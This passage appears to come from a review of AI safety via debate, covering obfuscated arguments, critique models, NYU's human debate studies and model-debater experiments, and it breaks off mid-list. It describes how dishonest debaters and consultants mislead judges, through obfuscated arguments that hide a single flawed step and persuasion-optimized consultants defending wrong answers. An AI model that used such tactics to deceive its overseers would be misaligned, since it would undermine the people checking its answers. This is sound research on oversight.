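Telling judges to reject any long argument that the opponent says contains a flaw would not solve the problem, because a liar can say the same about a sound argument. If an honest argument has 100 true steps, the liar can insist that one of them must be false but claim not to know which, and the judge again has time to check only one.

| | Honest argument (100 true steps) | Obfuscated argument (99 true, 1 false) |
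|---|---|---|
| Chance that the checked step is true | 100% | 99% |
| Chance of acceptance if an argument stands until someone shows a flaw | 100% | 99% |
| Chance of acceptance if the judge bans long arguments with an alleged flaw | 0% | 0% |

A judge who starts with even odds and sees one true step should think the argument 50.25% likely to be sound. That judgment is almost useless as a training reward, because a model would earn nearly the same for sound and unsound arguments under the first rule and exactly the same under the ban.

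The judge would have to check 50 of the 100 steps to have an even chance of catching the flaw. Barnes and Christiano point out that someone who can check most of the steps does not need a debate. The debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them. Random checks do work on arguments that fail only if they contain many flaws. If 30 of the 100 steps had to be false before the conclusion failed, checking ten at random would expose an unsound argument about 98% of the time.

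A judge can sometimes recognize an obfuscated argument by its appearance. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A liar claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without learning something about the secret factors. But the honest debater can offer a proof that the number is not prime, and perhaps convince the judge that a mistake in this proof would be much easier to find than the factors. Barnes and Christiano therefore did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice.

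They found no comparable sign in the physics arguments. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how anyone came to believe its conclusion, but an honest argument may not either, because honest debaters have to replace their intuitions with explicit steps that a layperson can follow. Honest arguments can also be long. The two that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison had dozens of claims and were still incomplete. In one of them, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert with years of experience solving such problems may be suspicious of an argument only because it feels messy, and cannot prove that to a judge.

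Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only answers in a complexity class called MA. This undid much of what the 2018 complexity argument had promised. Answers in MA have complete proofs of manageable length that a checker, who may use random sampling, can verify. MA is a modest extension of NP, the class that Irving and colleagues had associated with ordinary reinforcement learning. Debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

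The theoretical case for the problem is stronger than the experimental evidence. Irving and others had raised the theoretical difficulty years earlier. The physics debates led to the further claim that a liar can readily create the problem in ordinary language, but the published evidence for this is a few worked examples. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce more, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy in 2020, though theorists have proposed some since 2023.

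### Why the programme ended

The unresolved problem is the best-documented reason. Barnes and Christiano wrote that the next questions were probably better suited to machine learning experiments or theory than to experiments with people. When Filan interviewed Barnes four months later, she was still at OpenAI but no longer worked on debate. She said that changing the rules had fixed several earlier problems, but that this one would need "a completely different approach". She and Christiano thought that people and models know some things by step-by-step reasoning and others by having seen many examples, and that debate suits only the first kind of knowledge. Christiano was looking for a way to verify what a model has learned from examples, which he called "learning the prior" or "imitative generalization".

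People were also leaving. Barnes said in the interview that Christiano, who had worked with her at OpenAI, was starting his own research organization. Irving, one of the four main researchers in 2019, appears in the December 2020 post only among those thanked for comments. Losing the people who had invented and led the work presumably made it harder to continue, but neither the post nor the interview gives the departures as a reason, and Barnes had stopped working on debate without leaving.

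OpenAI's later publications on helping human evaluators concentrated on critiques, in which a model points out errors in an answer and a person judges them. This is a debate with only an answer and one reply. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques by imitating human examples. William Saunders had built the web interface for the 2020 debates, and Ouyang was also a co-author. People looking for faults in summaries found about 50% more when they saw the model's critiques. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw, evaluators found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

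Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to tell that an answer was flawed. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can similarly tell that it is flawed without being able to explain how. These models, however, may simply have been poor at explaining what they knew.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of it. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the critic alone. The critic was rewarded for pleasing raters, and the model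 that wrote the code was not learning to withstand its criticism, so this was not debate training.

The turn to critiques is well documented, but it is not documented as a cause of the earlier programme's end. The first of the two critique papers appeared eighteen months after Barnes and Christiano's post, and neither paper's introduction mentions obfuscated arguments as a motive. Saunders and colleagues chose critiques as a simple and natural form of assistance. McAleese and colleagues objected that other debate research mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories the judge had not read. They called this setting "invaluable" for early work but wanted evidence from realistic tasks such as reviewing code.

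## Debates for human readers at New York University, 2021–2023

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University turned to debate because language models often gave false answers that sounded right, and users who could not check an answer had no good way to tell. The group thought a system might do better if it argued for each of two competing answers and let the user choose. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid people to write such arguments, as an initial step towards training models to write them. They tested the arguments on human readers first to find out whether a model that learned to write them would be useful.

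The NYU group had training in mind from the start, but at this stage it meant teaching a model to imitate good arguments, not rewarding it for winning. By 2023 the group had another reason to work with people. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest debaters they could find, to stand in for future AI systems. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described the larger aim as getting language models to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. He cared more about being able to trust the answers than about getting an answer to every question.

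### Sandwiching

Oversight methods are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but testing them requires questions with known answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this, using health advice as an example. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and treatments, but when asked about an illness, it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted to see whether people without medical training could get good advice from it without help from doctors, who would only grade the result at the end. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

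*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea in more detail. The non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts check. The researchers then revise the oversight method and repeat the experiment until they have a method that works on the first attempt. The method has to work the first time because nobody would be able to catch the mistakes of a model more capable than any expert.

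Bowman and colleagues simplified this in two ways. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. They expected research to go best if it started with these simplifications, and planned to remove them once it was clearer which methods showed promise. They listed debate as a candidate, noting that researchers can approximate it by prompting a model but that the full method requires training the two sides against each other. This is the clearest reason anyone in the group gave for leaving training out.

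Bowman and colleagues tried the design with an ordinary chat assistant. Participants had five minutes to answer a four-option question about a long story. They were right 49% of the time alone and 77% with the assistant, while the assistant alone scored 67% at best. These figures come from only four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth who scored 89% without help and so hardly counted as a non-expert. Anthropic had trained the assistant to be helpful, so the trial could not show how people would cope with an adviser trying to mislead them.

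### The QuALITY stories

A reader of Cotra's post suggested that people who could do the task can easily be made into non-experts by giving them too little time or withholding some of the relevant facts. The NYU debate studies used each method in turn, with questions from the same dataset.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had built that dataset, *QuALITY*, to test how well models understand long documents. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging some 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), most of them science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. For each question, five people had 45 seconds to skim or search the text for the answer, and three to five others read the whole text with no time limit. The questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong make up a harder half of the dataset. The majority answer of the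 readers with unlimited time was still correct on 89% of these.

This made the questions suitable for sandwiching. Their answers are known, but finding them usually takes careful reading. Few people know the stories, so a judge can seldom answer from memory. For the debate experiments, the group reduced each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so that guessing would score 50%.

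### Arguments for readers in a hurry

In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each writer read a story and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, adding one to three short quotes from the text. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend. Each debate consisted of two opening statements, written without seeing the other side's argument.

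The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Some had only the story, some also had both writers' quotes, and some had the story, the quotes and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition.

Parrish and colleagues picked the wrong option in three ways and reported accuracy separately for each group of questions. With the story alone, judges were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on the group. Adding the quotes raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding the arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy in all three groups, to between 67.7% and 71.7%.

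Lack of time does not seem to explain this. In pilot tests, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy, and in the main study judges typically answered after about a minute. Distrust may have contributed, since 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had come to ignore the arguments, some after being misled. But these judges were as accurate as the rest. Judges also slightly favored longer arguments and answers with more quotes, though neither feature is strongly related to whether an answer is correct.

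Even in the quotes-only condition, judges saw part of a debate, because two people with opposing assignments had picked the quotes. This competition over evidence helped the judges, but the arguments written around the quotes added no further benefit. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was because neither writer responded to the other's argument, and thought that debaters might need to reply to each other for debate to help.

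They tested this in a sequel. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired ten writers to attack the arguments from the single-turn study. They also recruited better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 freelancers after a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could now abstain. Under one payment scheme it was worth abstaining when less than 60% sure, and under a stricter one when less than 75% sure. After the counter-arguments, the judges' answers divided as follows:

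| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% scheme, story and quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% scheme, arguments added | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% scheme, story and quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% scheme, arguments added | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between having and not having the arguments was statistically significant. Poorly written arguments are unlikely to be the reason. Team members rated a sample of the arguments for how close they came to the best possible case, and every type averaged above 7 out of 10. Most of the counter-arguments also answered the argument they opposed. The raters noticed that some questions, such as ones about a story's mood, were open to honest disagreement, and they suspected that these made the dataset especially hard to debate. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not a helpful format for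 reading comprehension, though it might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

### Hiding the story

In the next study, the group no longer rushed the judges but did not let them read the story. This setup, in which the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, is called information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of practice in Jewish legal argument. They ran the experiment from February to August 2023.

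The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each had 750 characters per round, up to 250 of which could be quotes. The software marked the quotes as genuine, so the judge could rely on the wording even while doubting everything else. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, asked questions if they wished, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

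$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and calls it even scores −1. Confident mistakes are expensive, since giving the right answer only a 10% chance costs 3.3 points. Extra rounds are cheap by comparison. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth its price if it can be expected to bring a well-founded confidence of 92%.

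Unlike the 2018 proposal, the rules had the experimenters assign the answers and let the judge talk to the debaters. A proven lie also did not automatically lose the debate, because even honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In practice, judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the consultant argued, as usual, for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, and had twice as much space per round as a debater. The researchers also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, and used human judges throughout.

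| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debates took fewer rounds. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have been right only about 92.5% of the time, because some of the questions were faulty or ambiguous. The average judge in a human consultancy received a score of −1.24, worse than if they had given both answers equal probability at the start and stopped there.

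The ten-point difference is not very secure. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance was 0.04, or 0.0487 after adjusting for differences between judges, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The team added consultancy only in June 2023, so the two conditions involved somewhat different people at different times. Some of the debates also shared a question. The result is a reasonable first indication that an opponent helps, but the exact size of the effect is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

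The judges' mistakes suggest how an opponent might help. The researchers read all of them, about 25 in each human condition. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence an opponent would have had every reason to quote. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed evidence that would have helped, and in a third the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

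### GPT-4 as a debater

Judges were no more accurate when GPT-4 faced an opponent than when it argued alone as a consultant, apparently because it was bad at lying. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant defended a wrong answer, and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were right only 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended the right answer, because its lies were easy to spot but its honest arguments were too weak to remove doubt. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story as the human experts did, and often repeated quotes. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that better prompts might have produced a better debater, and that GPT-4's training to be honest may have held it back.

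Judges were right 84% of the time when skilled people debated and 78% when GPT-4 did. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues unopposed, they were right 74% of the time with skilled people and 80% with GPT-4. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* concludes that debate becomes more reliable as debaters grow more skilled, while consultancy becomes less reliable. If that trend is real, debate will become more useful for supervising AI systems as they get stronger. But neither difference between GPT-4 and people was statistically significant, and two kinds of debater are not enough to establish a trend, especially when they differ in much more than skill.

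### Why the results differed

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why they found a benefit where the earlier studies had not. Their judges could not read the story, could question the debaters, and could always ask for another round.

Access to the story probably mattered a great deal. In the earlier studies, judges could click on a quote to see it in the text, and a few minutes of reading around it may have helped them more than a one-sided summary. (Michael and colleagues say both earlier studies allowed 90 seconds with the text, but judges in the two-turn study had five minutes.) When the story is hidden, the judge has only what the debaters provide, which makes it much easier for debate to have an effect, good or bad.

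The number of rounds is a less convincing explanation. The successful debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, and in a later experiment with model debaters, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. It may matter more whether debaters expect to have to defend their claims. In the two-turn study, the people who wrote the counter-arguments were attacking text that others had written for an earlier experiment, and nobody had to defend a claim of their own. Letting the judge speak may also have helped. In pilots for the 2023 study, when the judge couldn't ask questions, honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been and agreed to stop too soon.

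The debaters' skill is harder to assess. The 2023 debaters had competitive experience and met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong, but the earlier writers were selected professionals working for bonuses. The earlier judges were strangers paid by the task, whereas the 2023 judges had argued for wrong answers themselves and knew how it was done.

The studies differ most in what they compared. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best quotes from both sides. Michael and colleagues asked whether an opponent helps someone who would otherwise rely on one adviser of unknown honesty. Both answers can be correct. The earlier studies never had judges decide from one side's argument alone. The 2023 study never showed judges both sides' quotes without the arguments, so the quotes might again have provided most of the help. The accuracy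 figures cannot settle this, because the judges' access to the text and the choice of questions both changed between the studies.

### A gap in information or a gap in reasoning?

The main objection to hiding a text is that it gives the debaters more information than the judge, but not more ability. A judge who hasn't read a passage can understand it as soon as someone quotes it, whereas a person supervising a very capable AI system might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In OpenAI's physics debates, for example, the judge struggled with the concepts, and there was no hidden text for the honest debater to quote.

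Michael and colleagues defended the design by arguing that future systems will know far more than their supervisors, just as the debaters know more than a judge who cannot read the story. Hiding the text also forces the judge to rely on the debate. The story was far too long to quote in full, and the average human debate revealed only 3.5% of it. Michael and colleagues saw this as a good sign for using debate on questions that draw on more material than any judge could read.

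This is a fair defence of information asymmetry as a model of one real problem, but it does not answer the objection, as Michael and colleagues largely conceded. They wrote that it was unclear how the result would carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion, and they raised the same doubt as Barnes and Christiano about knowledge absorbed from many examples. Their judges also did not start with strong opinions, so the study could not address the 2018 worry that people favour arguments for what they already believe.

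Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but they pointed out that their debates, unlike OpenAI's, were grounded in quotes. A dispute about a story tends to end at a sentence both sides can point to, which a long chain of physical reasoning does not provide. This finding is therefore weak evidence that obfuscated arguments would not be a problem in other kinds of debate.

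The NYU group later tried to create a gap in skill. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while language models argued for the answers. The group dropped the project in that form after two pilots, mainly because the models could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. This left the objection untested. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no text from human judges and still found that debates about science and technology raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

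### From human debates to training

Michael and colleagues thought their results meant that debate might soon belong in AI training, alongside RLHF or in place of it. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough for it to matter. He added that the evidence came from a single domain.

The plan in the 2023 paper largely follows the 2018 proposal. Debaters would choose their own answers and train by self-play, with a model of human judges evaluating the debates. Researchers would first collect hard questions with known answers in many fields and train the human judges. These judges would keep checking the model judge as the debaters improved.

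Michael and colleagues expected two difficulties in particular. First, a model judge might answer from its own knowledge and ignore the debate, so the debaters would learn little from its verdicts. Second, if all the debaters started as models already trained to be helpful and honest, they might never discover the best dishonest strategies. A more capable system could then use those strategies before any honest debater had learned to answer them. Michael and colleagues therefore thought that not all debaters should start as such models.

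The same worry applied to their own experiment, where judges may have reached 84% accuracy partly because the dishonest debaters gave up too easily or overlooked a winning strategy. The researchers could not rule this out by reading transcripts, because they would have had to invent the missing strategy and guess whether it would have worked. The only practical test they saw was to put debaters under much stronger pressure to win, which they thought might require AI debaters. The human study had also taken nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, and they expected to revise the rules much faster once models could debate. Samuel Arnesen, reporting on work with David Rein and Michael in *NYU Debate Training Update* (July 2024), called training models to debate an important next step.

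## Language models as debaters and judges, 2023–2024

In the NYU group's 2023 experiment, GPT-4 argued in some of the debates, and people judged. That December, Bowman called the main agenda "human-moderated AI-AI debate", which would have kept people as judges. But by then a team at Anthropic had put models in every role and begun to train them. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and NYU published debate studies with no new human participants. The first training runs came before most of the inference-time studies with models, and the two kinds of work overlapped for the rest of the period.

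In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Radhakrishnan wrote that Anthropic's earlier attempts to use language models as debaters had run into trouble because the models did not engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Once models could argue, they had an advantage over people as experimental subjects because, as Khan and colleagues point out, the experimenter can control a model's debating skill and match it against a copy of itself.

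Researchers replaced human judges with models mainly to save money and time. Kenton and colleagues wrote that they used model judges to reduce cost and iterate faster. Khan and colleagues used both human and model judges, and their human trials took more than a thousand hours of paid work. Because people remember what they have read, a human judge could answer only one question about each story, which left 200 usable questions. A model judge carries no memory from one question to the next, and Kenton and colleagues could make about five million model calls in a single study.

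The researchers also hoped to learn something about debate training without doing it. Radhakrishnan first ran debates without training the models, to "derisk" reinforcement learning runs that would be slow and expensive. Kenton and colleagues thought it sensible to check how debate works at inference time before using it for training. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to imitate optimization against a judge.

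### Anthropic's training runs

Radhakrishnan wanted to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2, then Anthropic's newest, were good enough for research on debate. The work followed a joint Anthropic and NYU agenda that departed from the 2018 proposal in several ways. The judge would consider the whole transcript, not just the last disputed point. The debate would have no fixed structure, because the debaters and the judge were supposed to learn what worked. The experimenters would also train the judge, using questions whose answers they knew.

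The questions came from QuALITY, and the story was hidden from the judge. Because models had struggled with longer exchanges, each debater wrote only one argument and never saw its opponent's. Software checked every quote against the story and marked it as verified or unverified.

One model wrote the arguments for both sides, and its reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a logit of *a* and answer B a logit of *b*, the argument for A gets a reward of *a* − *b* and the argument for B gets *b* − *a*. Since *a* − *b* is the natural logarithm of the judge's odds for A, a judge that is 90% sure of A gives the two arguments rewards of about +2.2 and −2.2. Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a model that scored the general quality of the writing, but this proved unnecessary.

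While the debater learned to win, the judge learned from the answer key. A "blind" judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, received the same training as a control. Radhakrishnan trained on 1,586 questions and tested on another 500:

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Seeing the arguments raised the judge's accuracy by about 6 percentage points before training and about 11 after it. Memorized answers do not explain the improvement, since the test questions were new and the blind judge did not improve on them. But each figure in the table averages over debaters of every strength, so the improvement is evidence only that the judge became better at judging debates. Training the judge required an answer key, which would not exist for the questions debate is meant for.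 Radhakrishnan proposed a stricter test in which researchers would train the judge on some tasks, freeze it, and then train the debaters on a new task.

Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, and selecting the best of several arguments improved performance further. A reading of about 30 debates suggested that the trained debater had got better at finding evidence for its side. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan attributed this to the models' limited abilities and concluded that debate showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting".

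### Selecting debaters for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues found the same relationship without training their debaters by reinforcement learning. They also hid a QuALITY story from the judge. In each of three rounds, the two models wrote at the same time, so they could respond only to earlier rounds. Each debater had 150 words per round and a consultant had 300, so that the judge would read about the same amount in either condition.

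Best-of-N sampling, with N usually set to 16, made the debaters more persuasive. In each round it worked as follows:

1. The debater writes 16 versions of its argument.
2. A second model, which cannot see the story either, reads each version next to a placeholder in which the opponent merely insists on being right.
3. The software keeps the version that makes the second model most confident in the debater's answer.

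The procedure uses no answer key, so it selects for whatever persuades the reader, whether true or false.

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of their debates equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

The rating scale sets Claude 2.1 without selection at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection averaged 141 across the model judges, which corresponds to winning about 69% of its debates against that baseline. Each debater argued both sides of every question, so that no debater gained an advantage from being assigned the easier answer.

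This debater then argued against a copy of itself in front of model and human judges:

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | not tested |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and reading the story.

The tournament's twenty debaters were built from four language models, with varying amounts of selection or revision. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When Khan and colleagues matched debaters against copies of themselves on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated ones. The researchers took this as weak evidence for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

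The evidence is weak partly because the choice of language model affected the ratings more than selection among arguments did. GPT-4-Turbo is more persuasive than GPT-3.5, but it probably also reads better, and either difference could help the judge. Selecting among a single model's arguments is closer to what training does, and it also raised accuracy, but it worked best when the same model chose the arguments and judged the debate. When a different model chose them, the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later described the relationship as ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4.

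In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as selection made consultants more persuasive, because consultants defending wrong answers improved the most. Khan and colleagues suggested that their models had already learned to defend right answers well during earlier training, so selection mostly helped them find better ways to deceive.

An overly agreeable judge would produce the same pattern. Arnesen and colleagues report that the judge in this study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Consultants defended the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge that agrees 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time. In a debate, the judge hears two opposing claims and cannot agree with both. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy with model judges therefore reflects the judges' agreeableness, a known defect that better training might remove.

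### People as judges of model debates

The human results are less open to this objection. Khan and colleagues hired 30 people and kept 21, selected for how well they agreed with each other and explained their answers rather than for accuracy. After five weeks of trying different versions, they collected 953 judgements for the final test. Debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points, as it had with human debaters at NYU. The difference was statistically significant whether judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or questioned the models as they went along (p = 0.048). All 953 judgements concerned the same 47 questions, so they provide less independent evidence than 953 judgements on separate questions would.

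Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read finished transcripts. This counts against one of the NYU group's explanations for its own positive result, which was that its judges could ask questions.

In the earlier NYU study, judges did no better with GPT-4 debaters than with GPT-4 consultants. Khan and colleagues used newer models and selected their best arguments, either of which might explain why the two studies' results differed. Their human judges did worse when weaker models debated. But the human judges were about equally accurate with two weaker debaters that the model judges had rated very differently, which suggests that different arguments persuade people and models. If so, a debater trained against a model judge may learn arguments that would not work on people.

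Model judges had other weaknesses. They preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse, and sometimes changed their verdict when the experimenters swapped the order of the answers. They sometimes believed quotes that the software had marked as unverified. They were also overconfident, whereas the human judges were slightly underconfident after debates. Discarding human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

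Khan and colleagues read every debate and consultancy that a human judge had got wrong. In 67% of these debates, the debater defending the right answer had used evidence badly, usually by missing a decisive quote. In 74% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. They concluded that the debaters' skill limited human accuracy more than anything the judges did.

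### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested a model judge on the debaters' quotes without their arguments, a condition the 2023 NYU study had not included. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when it saw only the quotes, less accurate when it saw quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because they thought people would find quotes alone unnatural to read. Most of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mainly on the quotes.

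The competition to find evidence helped this judge, and software guaranteed that the evidence was real. The reasoning around the quotes helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They expected useful debates in other fields to rest on evidence that someone can check, such as experimental data in physics. Kenton and colleagues doubted that human supervisors would have such a reliable tool when overseeing very capable systems.

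### Debates with nothing hidden

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. When GPT-4 both debated and judged, the judge did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of ten standard tests. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Judging GPT-4's debates did not help Claude 2, a weaker model, either.

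One reason was that a judge who has seen the question can ignore the debate and rely on what it already knows. Another was that models assigned a wrong answer to a question with an obvious right one often conceded or pointed out their own mistake. Khan and colleagues attributed this to the models' training to be honest, and found that changing the instructions did not help. Such concessions also make the judge look more accurate than it is. On very hard science questions, the debaters did not know enough to make a good case for either answer.

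Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five others covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science, with nothing hidden from the judge. The ninth used college-level questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models of differing ability served as judges.

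Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The harder test was whether debate helped the judge more than answering alone, with no access to the article:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
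| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden, the QuALITY result held for three of the four judges, but all four did even better when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 gained from debate, and a p-value of 0.037 for one judge out of four is not strong evidence. On the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could serve as judge, debate made no significant difference.

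Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow their arguments. They described the benefit of debate for these two judges as small or absent. Arnesen and colleagues cite a more favourable 2024 result by George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller, who found that GPT-3.5 could supervise GPT-4-level debaters on knowledge questions.

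Some of the failures came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge did not act on it. This goes against the premise of debate that a weaker judge can recognize a flaw once someone points it out. In 12 TruthfulQA debates that the judge got wrong, the most common problem was an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

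Kenton and colleagues suspected that these models judged poorly because they lacked practice. Developers train language models to answer questions directly and choose training methods based on how well the models do so in tests, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Kenton and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the models (training them further on examples) to judge debates. Experiments by Khan and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on debates between people, give this idea some support. The model judged better after training on the correct answers, but worse after training to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Those debates were about stories hidden from the judge, so they do not show that fine-tuning would help a judge follow a logical argument.

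Kenton and colleagues also had mixed results when they made debaters more persuasive. Selecting the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not noticeably improve the judge's accuracy, which they called "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. Stronger debating models raised accuracy, mainly when the judge could not see the article, but by less than in the study by Khan and colleagues. Kenton's team chose from fewer samples than Khan's and had the debating model itself pick the most persuasive argument, so their selection may have been too weak to show an effect.

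### From self-play to preference training at NYU

Arnesen and colleagues used training instead of selection. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model whose parameters anyone can download, in a version that could read a whole QuALITY story. They first trained it to imitate speeches from the earlier human debates at NYU and from the GPT-4-Turbo debates of Khan and colleagues. Once it could debate competently, they trained it to win.

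Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as their judge. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before any consultant had trained against it. The researchers fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies, which made it more accurate and better calibrated, though about a tenth of those verdicts were probably wrong. Unlike Radhakrishnan, they never showed the judge an answer key.

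They trained the debaters with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of outputs in which one is better than the other. To get these pairs, they had the model debate a copy of itself and branched the debate:

1. The program picks one side as the target, which writes two alternative opening speeches. The opponent writes one.
2. Each opening leads to a separate continuation, in which the target again writes two alternative speeches and the opponent one.
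3. This produces four complete debates, and the judge gives its confidence in the target's answer at the end of each.
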